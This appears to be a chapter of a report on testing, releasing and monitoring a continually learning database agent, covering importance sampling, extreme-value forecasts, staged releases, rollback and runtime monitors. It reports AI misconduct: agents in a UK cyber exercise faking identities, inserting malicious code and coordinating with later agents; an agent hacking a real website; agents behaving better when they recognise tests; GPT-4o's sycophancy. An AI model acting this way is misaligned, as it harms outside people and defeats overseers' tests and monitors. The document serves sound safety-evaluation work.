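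**Adversarial search** uses an optimiser to look for inputs that cause a failure. It changes an input a little at a time and keeps the changes that make the harmful output more likely. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to come up in use, but can miss common ones if it changes the wrong part of the input or gets stuck. Finding no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety, although any failure the search does find is real.

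Rewording a request can make a harmful answer more likely, even when nobody has optimised the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The engineers should therefore reword each disk alert several times before concluding that the agent handles it safely.

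**Replay of real work** gives a new version the situations that earlier versions faced and records what it proposes, without carrying anything out. The mix of situations is realistic, so replay can directly estimate how often the new version fails. If it proposes no bad deletion in last quarter's 45,000 recorded decisions, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 15,000 for work like last quarter's. Engineers can also judge the proposals with hindsight, because they now know which tables someone needed later. They have to remove any notes written after the date of each decision, or the agent may read the answer in them.

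Replay tests single decisions better than whole trajectories, because once the new version acts differently from the old one, the record can't show what would have happened next. The record also can't contain a type of database that the company hasn't used yet.

**Simulated long deployments** can reveal delayed effects of an agent's actions by running it for months of simulated time on copied servers, with software playing the users. For example, if the agent deletes a finance table needed for the quarterly report, and the simulation includes that report, a simulated user will complain within hours of real time. The agent can also save notes and receive new weights during the simulation, so engineers can see what it learns. The failure rate measured this way depends on how realistic the simulated users and databases are.

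| Method | What it shows best | What it shows about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-based scenarios | How the agent handles a known danger | The failure rate in that situation, but not how often the situation arises |
| Automated auditing | Dangers the engineers didn't think of | Little, because the auditor chooses the situations |
| Adversarial search | Whether a failure is possible at all | Almost nothing |
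| Replay of real work | Single decisions in familiar work | A direct estimate, if future work resembles past work |
| Simulated long deployments | Delayed harm and the effects of learning | An estimate for the simulated world only |

A company can also build tests from its own incidents, as "Turning an observed failure into a lasting correction" explains.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common during a test and then corrects for having done so. Engineers collect outputs from a proposal model, an altered version of the agent that fails more often. They give each output a weight equal to its probability under the real agent divided by its probability under the proposal model. With k outputs x₁ to x_k, the estimated failure rate in one situation is

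estimate = (1/k) × sum of [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] × h(x_i)

Here p is the output's probability under the real agent, q is its probability under the proposal model, and h is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.

Suppose the database agent can destroy customer orders in two ways: by deleting the orders table itself, or by emptying another table with the option that also empties every table referring to it. The engineers take 1,000 outputs from the proposal model:

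| Harmful command | Probability, real agent | Probability, proposal model | Weight | Times seen | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the orders table | 0.00008 | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 400 | 0.08 |
| Empty the other table with the option | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 |

The total weight is 0.10. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct failure rate, 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If the engineers took 1,000 outputs from the real agent instead, they would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

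The method needs a proposal model that can fail in every way the real agent can. If the proposal model never used the dangerous option, the estimate would always be 0.00008, however many outputs the engineers collected. If it used the option once in 10,000 outputs on average, most tests of 1,000 outputs would still give about 0.00008. A test in which the option came up once would give about 0.00028, because that output has a weight of 0.2.

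Angell and colleagues build the proposal model by steering the original model. They record its activations on safe and unsafe examples, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference to the activations as it generates text. To keep the steered model close to the original, they blend the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few words. Blending also keeps every output of the original model possible.

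Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But 10,000 ordinary samples can't check much smaller probabilities, so the estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 is an extrapolation that nobody has verified by direct sampling.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents its agent's model from another firm probably can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models without long reasoning. They give a formula for conversations with many turns but didn't test it. The formula multiplies the weights from successive turns. If each of 100 steps had a weight of either 0.8 or 1.25, the weight of a whole trajectory could be anywhere from about 2 in 10 billion to about 5 billion, and a handful of trajectories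 could determine the entire estimate.

Engineers can apply the same correction to situations. If tables that are read only once a quarter make up 1% of real deletions, engineers might draw half of their tests from such tables and give each of those tests a weight of 0.02. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), an early study, used importance sampling over inputs in this way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, but the event is still that the model's most likely next token is one particular token, which is far simpler than an agent losing a company's records during a long task.

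### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Extreme-value forecasting estimates how bad the worst situations in real use will be from the worst ones in a smaller test. Jones and colleagues begin with the elicitation probability, the chance p that a given input produces the harmful behaviour. Even an input that has never caused harm has such a probability, so a test without failures still shows which inputs came closest. They convert each probability to a score:

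ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should often follow a straight line. If S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, the relation is

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n inputs, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ_n = −(log n + b) / a

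For the database agent, imagine a test of 1,000 situations whose ten highest scores fit a line with a = −4.6 and b = −13.8:

| Share of situations at least this dangerous | Score | Chance of a bad deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

The agent takes 100,000 irreversible actions in 200 days, so the company should expect one situation during that time where the chance of a bad deletion is roughly one in five. To estimate the chance of at least one bad deletion in that period, the company would have to combine the chances from all the situations, including the low-risk ones.

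Jones and colleagues tested these forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

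In another experiment, closer to the work of agents, researchers gave a model various job instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose such an answer, and were off by 0.05 on average. A model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it does as an agent with real tools.

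In these experiments, real use was at most about a thousand times larger than the test, and the test inputs came from the same source as the inputs the forecast covered. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from real chatbot users and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example it was too low by a factor of about 60.

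They explain that a forecast can go wrong because the true tail curves away from the line, or because the test lacks a rare kind of input. The finance table is one such input. If all 1,000 test situations involve tables that applications read every day, the line describes only the danger from those tables, and fitting it better would not help. Real users' prompts are more varied than requests written by one model, which may be why the forecast did worse on real prompts than in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

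Angell and colleagues also predicted the risk well on requests that the forecast hadn't used, but their test was easier. They randomly split 25 paraphrases of each request, putting 30% in the test set that the forecast used and 70% in the set to predict, so almost every request in the second set had a paraphrase in the first.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a larger "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the model's results on the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They tried this on an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so most test sets of 96 layouts included no such layout, while nearly every deployment set of 1,920 included at least one. Training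 reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and also improved the agent's worst result.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained a language model to keep a password without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks a task's training signal when following it would raise that task's risk. The grid agent is a small network in a simple world, so the results don't show that the method works for an agent with a language model and database credentials.

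A forecast needs only about 1,000 test situations, so the database company's engineers could run them on each week's weights. They would have to measure very small probabilities in each situation, perhaps with importance sampling.

### Letting the agent learn in a sandbox

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how an agent may change after release, as well as its state at release. Engineers put a copy of the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and let it work and learn for a long time. They pause the learning at regular intervals to measure the agent's abilities and tendencies. Inputs can come from a fixed script, from simulated users who react to the agent, or from the agent's own choices.

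The results show which kinds of behaviour the agent can develop and how often it develops them. They also provide training data for a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts an agent's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming work. The monitor's forecasts should include uncertainty estimates so that engineers know when a forecast is no longer reliable.

For the database agent, the engineers might start 20 sandboxed copies and run each through 26 simulated weeks. Each week they would duplicate every copy, freeze the duplicate, test it on the hazard-based scenarios and then discard it, so that the running copy doesn't learn from the test. If none of the 20 copies becomes unsafe, the share of deployments that would go wrong could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the share is below 1% would take about 300 copies that all stay safe, no matter how many database deletions each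 one makes, because all the deletions by one copy depend on the same notes and weights.

The interval between measurements also matters, because weekly measurements could miss a dangerous habit that the agent picks up after one measurement and loses before the next. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) recommends measuring at every training step in safety-critical uses where possible, despite the extra computation.

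The two main obstacles to this approach are sensitivity to small differences and the existence of several stable patterns of behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn of both in any learning system. Sensitivity limits how far ahead a forecast is useful. For example, two copies of the database agent might differ by a single note and at first disagree on 0.01% of deletions. If their disagreement grows by half each week, it passes 1% after about 11 weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by less than six weeks.

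Engineers can test for this by giving identical copies of the agent the same work and then changing one note or the order of the tasks. The driving benchmark *ContinualDrive* (2026), which scores a series of weight updates against the original model, repeats training with different random seeds to separate the effect of the order from ordinary variation in training. The database engineers would need the same check.

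Sensitivity harms forecasts for a single copy more than estimates of how many copies will go wrong. Individual copies may change unpredictably while the share that becomes unsafe stays about the same. The database company also has little need to forecast six months ahead if it tests every week's weights anyway, because each forecast only has to hold until the next test.

The company has a greater problem if the agent can settle into any of several stable patterns of behavior. One copy might learn early to ask about doubtful tables, and another to delete them. Each pattern can reinforce itself, for example because the agent keeps retrieving the notes it already relies on. If 2% of deployments end in the dangerous pattern, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 sandboxed copies will develop it.

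Testing at short intervals doesn't solve this problem. Starting the copies with different customers, notes and early successes makes it more likely that at least one copy reaches the dangerous pattern, but the engineers can't know whether they have covered every starting point. As Pacchiardi and colleagues note, proving that an obstacle is absent is much harder than proving that it exists, which takes only one example. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a similar limit, that any test covers only a finite part of a learning agent's life.

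Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend using today's agents to find out how serious these obstacles are, then designing learning methods that are easier to test, such as update rules that make slightly different copies of an agent converge. Until such methods exist, a sandbox is more useful for finding bad patterns than for ruling them out.

### The UK exercise of July 2026

A recent exercise shows how hard it is to turn test failures into a rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked seven models to break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, all with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of these runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the simulation.

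In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, although Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that malware from the agents ran in at least 53 code repositories.

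The failure rate depends on what one counts:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so dividing them by 122 runs to get 16% would be misleading. The 10 runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The usual confidence intervals would therefore make the 21% for Mythos 5 look more certain than it is.

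These figures also depend on someone noticing the failures. The institute's general security monitoring detected the problem when data left through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now checking its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

The 21% can't be used as an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. It measures P(failure in s) for one unusual situation, in which the task was very hard, the filters were off and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The exercise didn't measure how often customers create similar conditions, or how often the normal filters would stop the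 agent. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

The exercise showed that this behaviour is possible and that a test can endanger people outside it. Schwarzer and Niekum cite this danger as a reason to forecast severe failures instead of inducing many of them. The database company's sandbox should therefore have no network connection to the live servers and no working credentials for them.

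### When the agent recognises a test

All these methods rely on the agent behaving in tests as it would in real work. An agent that recognises tests may be more careful in them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a learning agent might come to do this without intending to deceive, by picking up on the formal wording and systematic questions that testers tend to use. Cursor's Federico Cassano has observed a model behaving differently in fake environments.

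In the UK exercise, according to Herald Business, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the entire internet it saw might be a simulation. When the websites responded normally, it concluded that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably real and continued its attack. The institute's own analysis is mixed on what the agent believed at each point, so the case doesn't show that it would have behaved better if it had been sure from the start that the sites were real.

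Agents also make the opposite mistake of treating a real system as a test. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports a separate incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, after the testers wrongly told it that it had no internet access. If the database agent learned from many tests that deletions have no consequences, it might become careless on a live server that looked like a copy.

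These incidents don't show how often models recognise tests, but the effect on an estimate is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of its tests and never fails in those. If it behaves normally in the rest, then

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × real failure rate

If an agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves safely in those, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 real actions will appear as 1 in 10,000 during testing. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a test run with no failures. If a database agent completes 30,000 simulated deletions without a failure but recognises 80% of them as tests, only the other 6,000 are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000.

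The error will be larger if the most dangerous scenarios also look the most artificial. Importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts don't correct this error, because both rely on the agent's behaviour in the tests. More testing can make the problem worse if the agent keeps learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that the agent also learns from continuous testing, and may learn to pass tests instead of to be safe. Developers can prevent this by running each test on a copy of the agent, deleting the copy afterwards, and keeping the results out of the training data.

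The engineers can check how realistic their tests are by having a separate model sort a mixture of real and simulated sessions. If it sorts about half of them correctly, the obvious signs of simulation are probably gone. If it sorts 95% correctly, the agent may also be able to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Replay does well on this measure because the situations come from real work.

Testers can also run the same scenario twice, telling the agent in one run that it is a test and in the other that the server is live. If the agent deletes a database table only in the run described as a test, its belief about the stakes affects its behaviour, and the measured failure rate isn't reliable. If it behaves the same way both times, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because the agent may not have believed either statement.

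Reading the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test also helps, but an agent can recognise a test without writing that down. Engineers with access to the weights could try steering the model away from believing it is in a test, though this might also change other behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking directly whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour are still in place. This check wouldn't depend on how the agent acts in a test. Current methods for finding such mechanisms assume a fixed model, so the engineers might have to find them again after every weekly update.

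## Testing and releasing each update

Tests before release can't rule out rare failures, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than on real tasks. Some evidence about a new version therefore has to come from real use. In a staged release, the developer gathers that evidence gradually, which limits the damage a bad version can do before anyone notices.

### The steps of a staged release

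Each weekly release of the database agent could go through six steps:

1. Record the version. Engineers save the new weights, notes, instructions, tools and guardrails together under one label. They freeze the notes until the tests are over, because otherwise the agent they release won't be the one they tested.
2. Run the regression and safety tests. A regression test is a stored case that every later version must still handle correctly, such as a disk alert that tempts the agent to delete the finance department's quarterly table. Each case needs many runs. A version that gets a case wrong 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing one run, but only about a 5% chance of passing 60 in a row.
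3. Run the new version without letting it act, an arrangement known as shadow mode. The new version proposes actions for live tasks, but the scaffold carries out only the current version's actions. Engineers read the cases in which the two disagree.
4. Release the new version to a small share of the traffic. At 5%, it handles 500 tasks a day, including 25 irreversible actions. Engineers should pick its servers at random and give it its own copy of the notes. If the versions shared their notes, a bad note from the new version could mislead the old one too, and the comparison might show no difference.
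5. Compare the two versions, using measures and limits that the engineers chose in advance.
6. Widen the release, perhaps to 25% and then to everything, or roll back, which means returning to the earlier version.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had gone through several of these steps, but had to withdraw it within days. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

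The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

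Before launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and decided to launch.

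The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from usage data and user feedback. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, and they did. More users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, since testers will sometimes find a good model slightly odd, and OpenAI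 gives no figures for how often their unease has been a false alarm.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can block a launch even if they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to testers' impressions, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

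Letting strange behaviour block a launch helps only if someone judges the behaviour serious enough to stop it. Six months after making these promises, OpenAI measured ChatGPT's goblin habit and didn't find it alarming. The database company could be stricter and require engineers to explain every clear change in behaviour before release, even if it looks harmless. OpenAI has since paused and restored a long-running model, as "Turning an observed failure into a lasting correction" describes.

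### Restoring memory as well as weights

OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours, and in that time the database agent would perform 500 irreversible actions. Like OpenAI, its owner should therefore first make a change that takes minutes, such as sending every deletion back to an engineer. The owner can then restore the old version.

Restoring only the weights would create a combination that nobody has tested, last week's weights with this week's notes. If the new version had saved a note recommending a dangerous option, the old weights might well follow it. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. A full rollback of the database agent would cover more than the weights:

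| What may have changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Reinstall the saved weights |
| Notes and skills | Restore the saved copy and quarantine everything written since |
| Instructions, tools and guardrails | Restore the saved settings and disable any scripts the new version wrote |
| Sessions in progress | End them and start again, because their history contains the new version's reasoning |
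| Data for the next training run | Remove the new version's trajectories, or the next weights may learn the same habit |

The notes are the hardest part to restore, because the databases aren't restored with them. If the company moved its customer orders to another server on Wednesday, the notes saved on Monday would still give the old location, and restoring them could lead the agent to treat the new server as unimportant. An engineer has to go through the quarantined notes and bring back facts such as the move, but leave out procedures until someone has reviewed them. The engineer should restore warnings first, since losing one can be as dangerous as keeping a bad procedure.

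### How long a worse version stays hidden

OpenAI noticed its mistake within three days because sycophancy showed up in ordinary conversations. Rare failures take much longer to appear. For example, the current version might make 1 bad deletion per 1,000 irreversible actions, ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000, while the new version might make 2 per 1,000.

The company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, which statisticians call 80% power. Let p₀ be the old failure rate, which the company already knows from long experience, and p₁ the new one. For small rates, a calculation based on the normal distribution gives the number of actions needed:

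n ≈ [(1.645√p₀ + 0.842√p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 from the 80% power.

| Increase in the failure rate | Irreversible actions needed | At 5% of traffic | At full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 per 1,000 | about 8,000 | 320 days | 16 days |
| From 1 to 2 per 10,000 | about 80,000 | almost 9 years | 160 days |

These figures are slightly optimistic because the normal distribution ignores that failures come in whole numbers. An exact calculation for the first row gives a little over 9,000 actions. If the company doesn't know the old rate and has to measure both versions side by side, each version needs about 18,500 actions, which takes 74 days with the traffic split equally.

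Weekly updates don't leave enough time to reliably detect when a new version is twice as likely to make a bad deletion. At full traffic, each version takes 3,500 irreversible actions in its week. A version no worse than the old one would make 3.5 bad deletions on average, and a version twice as bad would make 7. To keep false alarms below 5%, the company would have to wait for eight bad deletions before raising the alarm, and it would then miss a doubling 60% of the time. At 5% of traffic, the worse version would have a 70% chance of getting through the week without a bad deletion. A five-hour cycle like Composer's would allow far too few actions to compare the versions.

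A small release is still useful against an obviously bad version. If 1 deletion in 20 is wrong, the agent has a 72% chance of making at least one mistake on its first day at 5% of traffic. It would wrongly delete about one table a day, instead of 25 at full traffic.

The company could update the weights less often. Monthly updates would leave time to detect a doubling in the rate of bad deletions, which takes 16 days at full traffic. But the worse version would make about 16 bad deletions in those 16 days, compared with 8 for the old one.

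Shadow mode needs fewer decisions because both versions face the same situations. Suppose the new version adds 1 bad deletion per 1,000 decisions and corrects none of the old version's mistakes. Over two weeks and 7,000 decisions, engineers should find about seven cases in which only the new version was wrong, and they have an 83% chance of finding at least five. If the versions were equally good and five cases turned up in which only one of them was wrong, the chance that it was the new version every time would be 1 in 32. The test takes 7,000 decisions instead of 37,000, and the new version deletes nothing while it runs. But the engineers have to recognise a bad proposal when they read it, and the method works less well for random slips, which may not recur when both versions face the same task.

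These comparisons should include a fixed, trusted version as well as last week's, as with the divergence penalty in training. If the failure rate rises by 10% a week, it doubles within eight weeks without any single update looking bad.

### Checking the results early

Engineers will want to check the results every morning, but with an ordinary statistical test, each check gives them another chance to reach a wrong conclusion.

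The trial for permanent data loss has a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 irreversible actions. The agent could pass after 60 days without a failure, 95 days with one or 126 days with two. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. If the company extends the trial after each failure and applies all three tests in turn, the chance rises to about 9%. If the company keeps extending the trial indefinitely, the agent is certain to pass eventually. Similarly, a company that checks daily whether a version is worse, and rolls it back at the first significant result, will roll back far more than 5% of its good versions.

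Some tests remain valid whenever the company chooses to stop. One of them compares how well two failure rates explain the record so far. After n actions with k failures, it calculates

E = (p₁/p₀)^k × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − k)

If the true rate is p₀, E moves up and down, but its expected value stays at 1 however many actions there have been. By Ville's inequality, the chance of E ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. The engineers can check E after every action and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches 20, and their total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

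With rates of 1 and 2 per 1,000, each failure doubles E, and every 1,000 clean actions divide it by about 2.7. If the failure rate has doubled, E takes about 8,500 actions on average to reach 20, roughly as long as the ordinary test. It is faster than the ordinary test when a version is much worse than expected. Five failures in the first 400 actions would raise the alarm, so at full traffic the company could act on the first day.

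The absence of an alarm doesn't show that a version is safe. To collect evidence that the failure rate hasn't doubled, the engineers swap p₀ and p₁ in the formula and again wait for the result to reach 20. This takes about 3,000 actions if there are no failures, and about 700 more for each failure. A version as safe as the old one would need nearly 20 days on average at full traffic to pass, so weekly updates are too frequent for this test as well. Both tests assume that the tasks are as hard as usual. A difficult week could cause a false alarm, and an easy one could let a bad version pass.

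### Near misses and other early signs

The company could get answers sooner by counting events that are more common than harm. For the database agent, useful early signs include proposals that the engineer rejects, commands that a guardrail blocks, and deletions proposed without first checking for a backup. Suppose there are 20 of these near misses for every bad deletion. Detecting an increase from 20 to 40 near misses per 1,000 actions takes about 390 actions, which is less than a day at full traffic and 16 days at 5%.

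Counting near misses helps only if near misses and harm rise together, and they may have different causes. For example, if the agent's 60-day rule is wrong, it can make every required check and still delete the finance department's table, so a count of skipped checks would not help predict the deletion.

A fall in near misses can be a bad sign. If the agent stops asking about doubtful tables, or a hurried engineer approves more of its requests, rejections fall even though the danger has grown. A better guardrail raises the number of near misses because it blocks more commands, even when the agent is no worse than before.

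Training on an early sign of harm makes that sign less reliable. OpenAI turned ChatGPT users' ratings into a reward because a thumbs-down usually meant that something was wrong with the answer. If the database agent loses reward for every rejected request, it may learn to write more convincing requests instead of proposing fewer bad deletions. The company should therefore keep at least one measure out of training. It could pick 100 approved deletions at random each month and check at the end of the next quarter whether anyone needed the data. This check is too slow to stop a release, but it shows whether the faster signs still track real harm.

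### Changes agreed in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem when the software in an approved device keeps changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has already authorised such plans, and that changes must stay within the device's intended use.

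This suits planned improvements better than open-ended learning, because the FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). Nobody can list in advance what an agent will learn from next week's work, but the developer can set the training method and the limits on the result.

The database company could write such a plan for its own use. The plan might allow weekly weight updates that pass every regression test and differ from the last fully tested version in fewer than 1% of recorded decisions. A new tool or an unfamiliar type of database would require a new 60-day trial. Setting these limits before seeing any results would make it harder for the engineers to talk themselves into a release.

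The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must pass another after any "substantial modification". Under *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

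The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The database agent could create a similar feedback loop if it recorded a bad deletion as a success and then trained on that record. However, an agent that only maintains a company's ordinary databases probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

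The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the part of the Act that contains Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 43 was not postponed, and its exception for learning systems is unchanged. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, which Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* confirms is still the general starting date, but it can have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems also apply. High-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether a year of small weekly updates would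 add up to a significant change.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the exception for learning systems covers only changes within the bounds of the original risk assessment. Providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first conformity assessment, which affects how the companies that supply, modify and use the system share the burden of later reassessments. An update that follows its plan could still cause harm. In Schnurr's hypothetical example, a hospital system that scores patients' risk before surgery gets a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Another company's system uses those scores to decide how closely to watch patients afterwards. Although unchanged, the second system may become worse at spotting patients in danger, because it now receives scores unlike those it was tested on.

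The legal status of staged releases is also uncertain. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An A/B test on real users could count as either. High-risk systems have a regulated route for real-world testing, but Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines should cover changes to human oversight as well as changes to the model. A company that stopped requiring human approval for a high-risk agent's actions might then need a new assessment, even if the agent stayed the same.

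## Monitoring the agent while it works

Comparing versions can take months to show that the database agent has started deleting the wrong tables more often. A monitor can stop a single bad deletion before anyone knows how often they happen.

### What to watch, when to step in and how

The simplest monitors read only the agent's commands and their results, which is enough to catch an attempt to delete a table called "customer_orders". A monitor has to read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to find out why the agent believes a table is unused. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can connect a deletion with a backup that the agent switched off ten steps earlier. Some changes show up only over weeks, such as a slow decline in how often the agent checks for backups.

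A monitor can check a command before it runs, watch the agent as it works and interrupt it, or read the logs afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor of the second kind. It reads the model's reasoning, its actions and the conversation, and can pause or end the conversation if it detects a potentially serious problem. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. That may be acceptable for an index rebuild, which an engineer can cancel halfway, but a table deletion can finish within a second, possibly before the monitor can stop it.

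A monitor that detects a problem can log it, refer it to a person, pause the work or block the action. Blocking isn't always safe. For example, if a monitor wrongly blocks a disk cleanup, the disk can fill up and stop the database.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, gives three reasons to monitor an agent more closely: high stakes, actions that are hard to reverse, and broad affordances. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions. The report recommends checks before actions, during them and across steps, because no single check catches everything. For the database agent, that might mean:

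| What the agent does | Stakes and reversibility | When to check | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a table of server statistics | Low stakes, nothing to undo | Afterwards, on a sample | Log it |
| Rebuilds an index | Moderate stakes, an engineer can cancel it | During the work | Pause |
| Deletes a table that has a tested backup | Moderate stakes, reversible with some effort | Before the action | Ask if in doubt |
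| Deletes a table that has no backup | High stakes, irreversible | Before the action | Block or ask |
| Changes its habits | Depends on the habit | Every week, across all tasks | Investigate |

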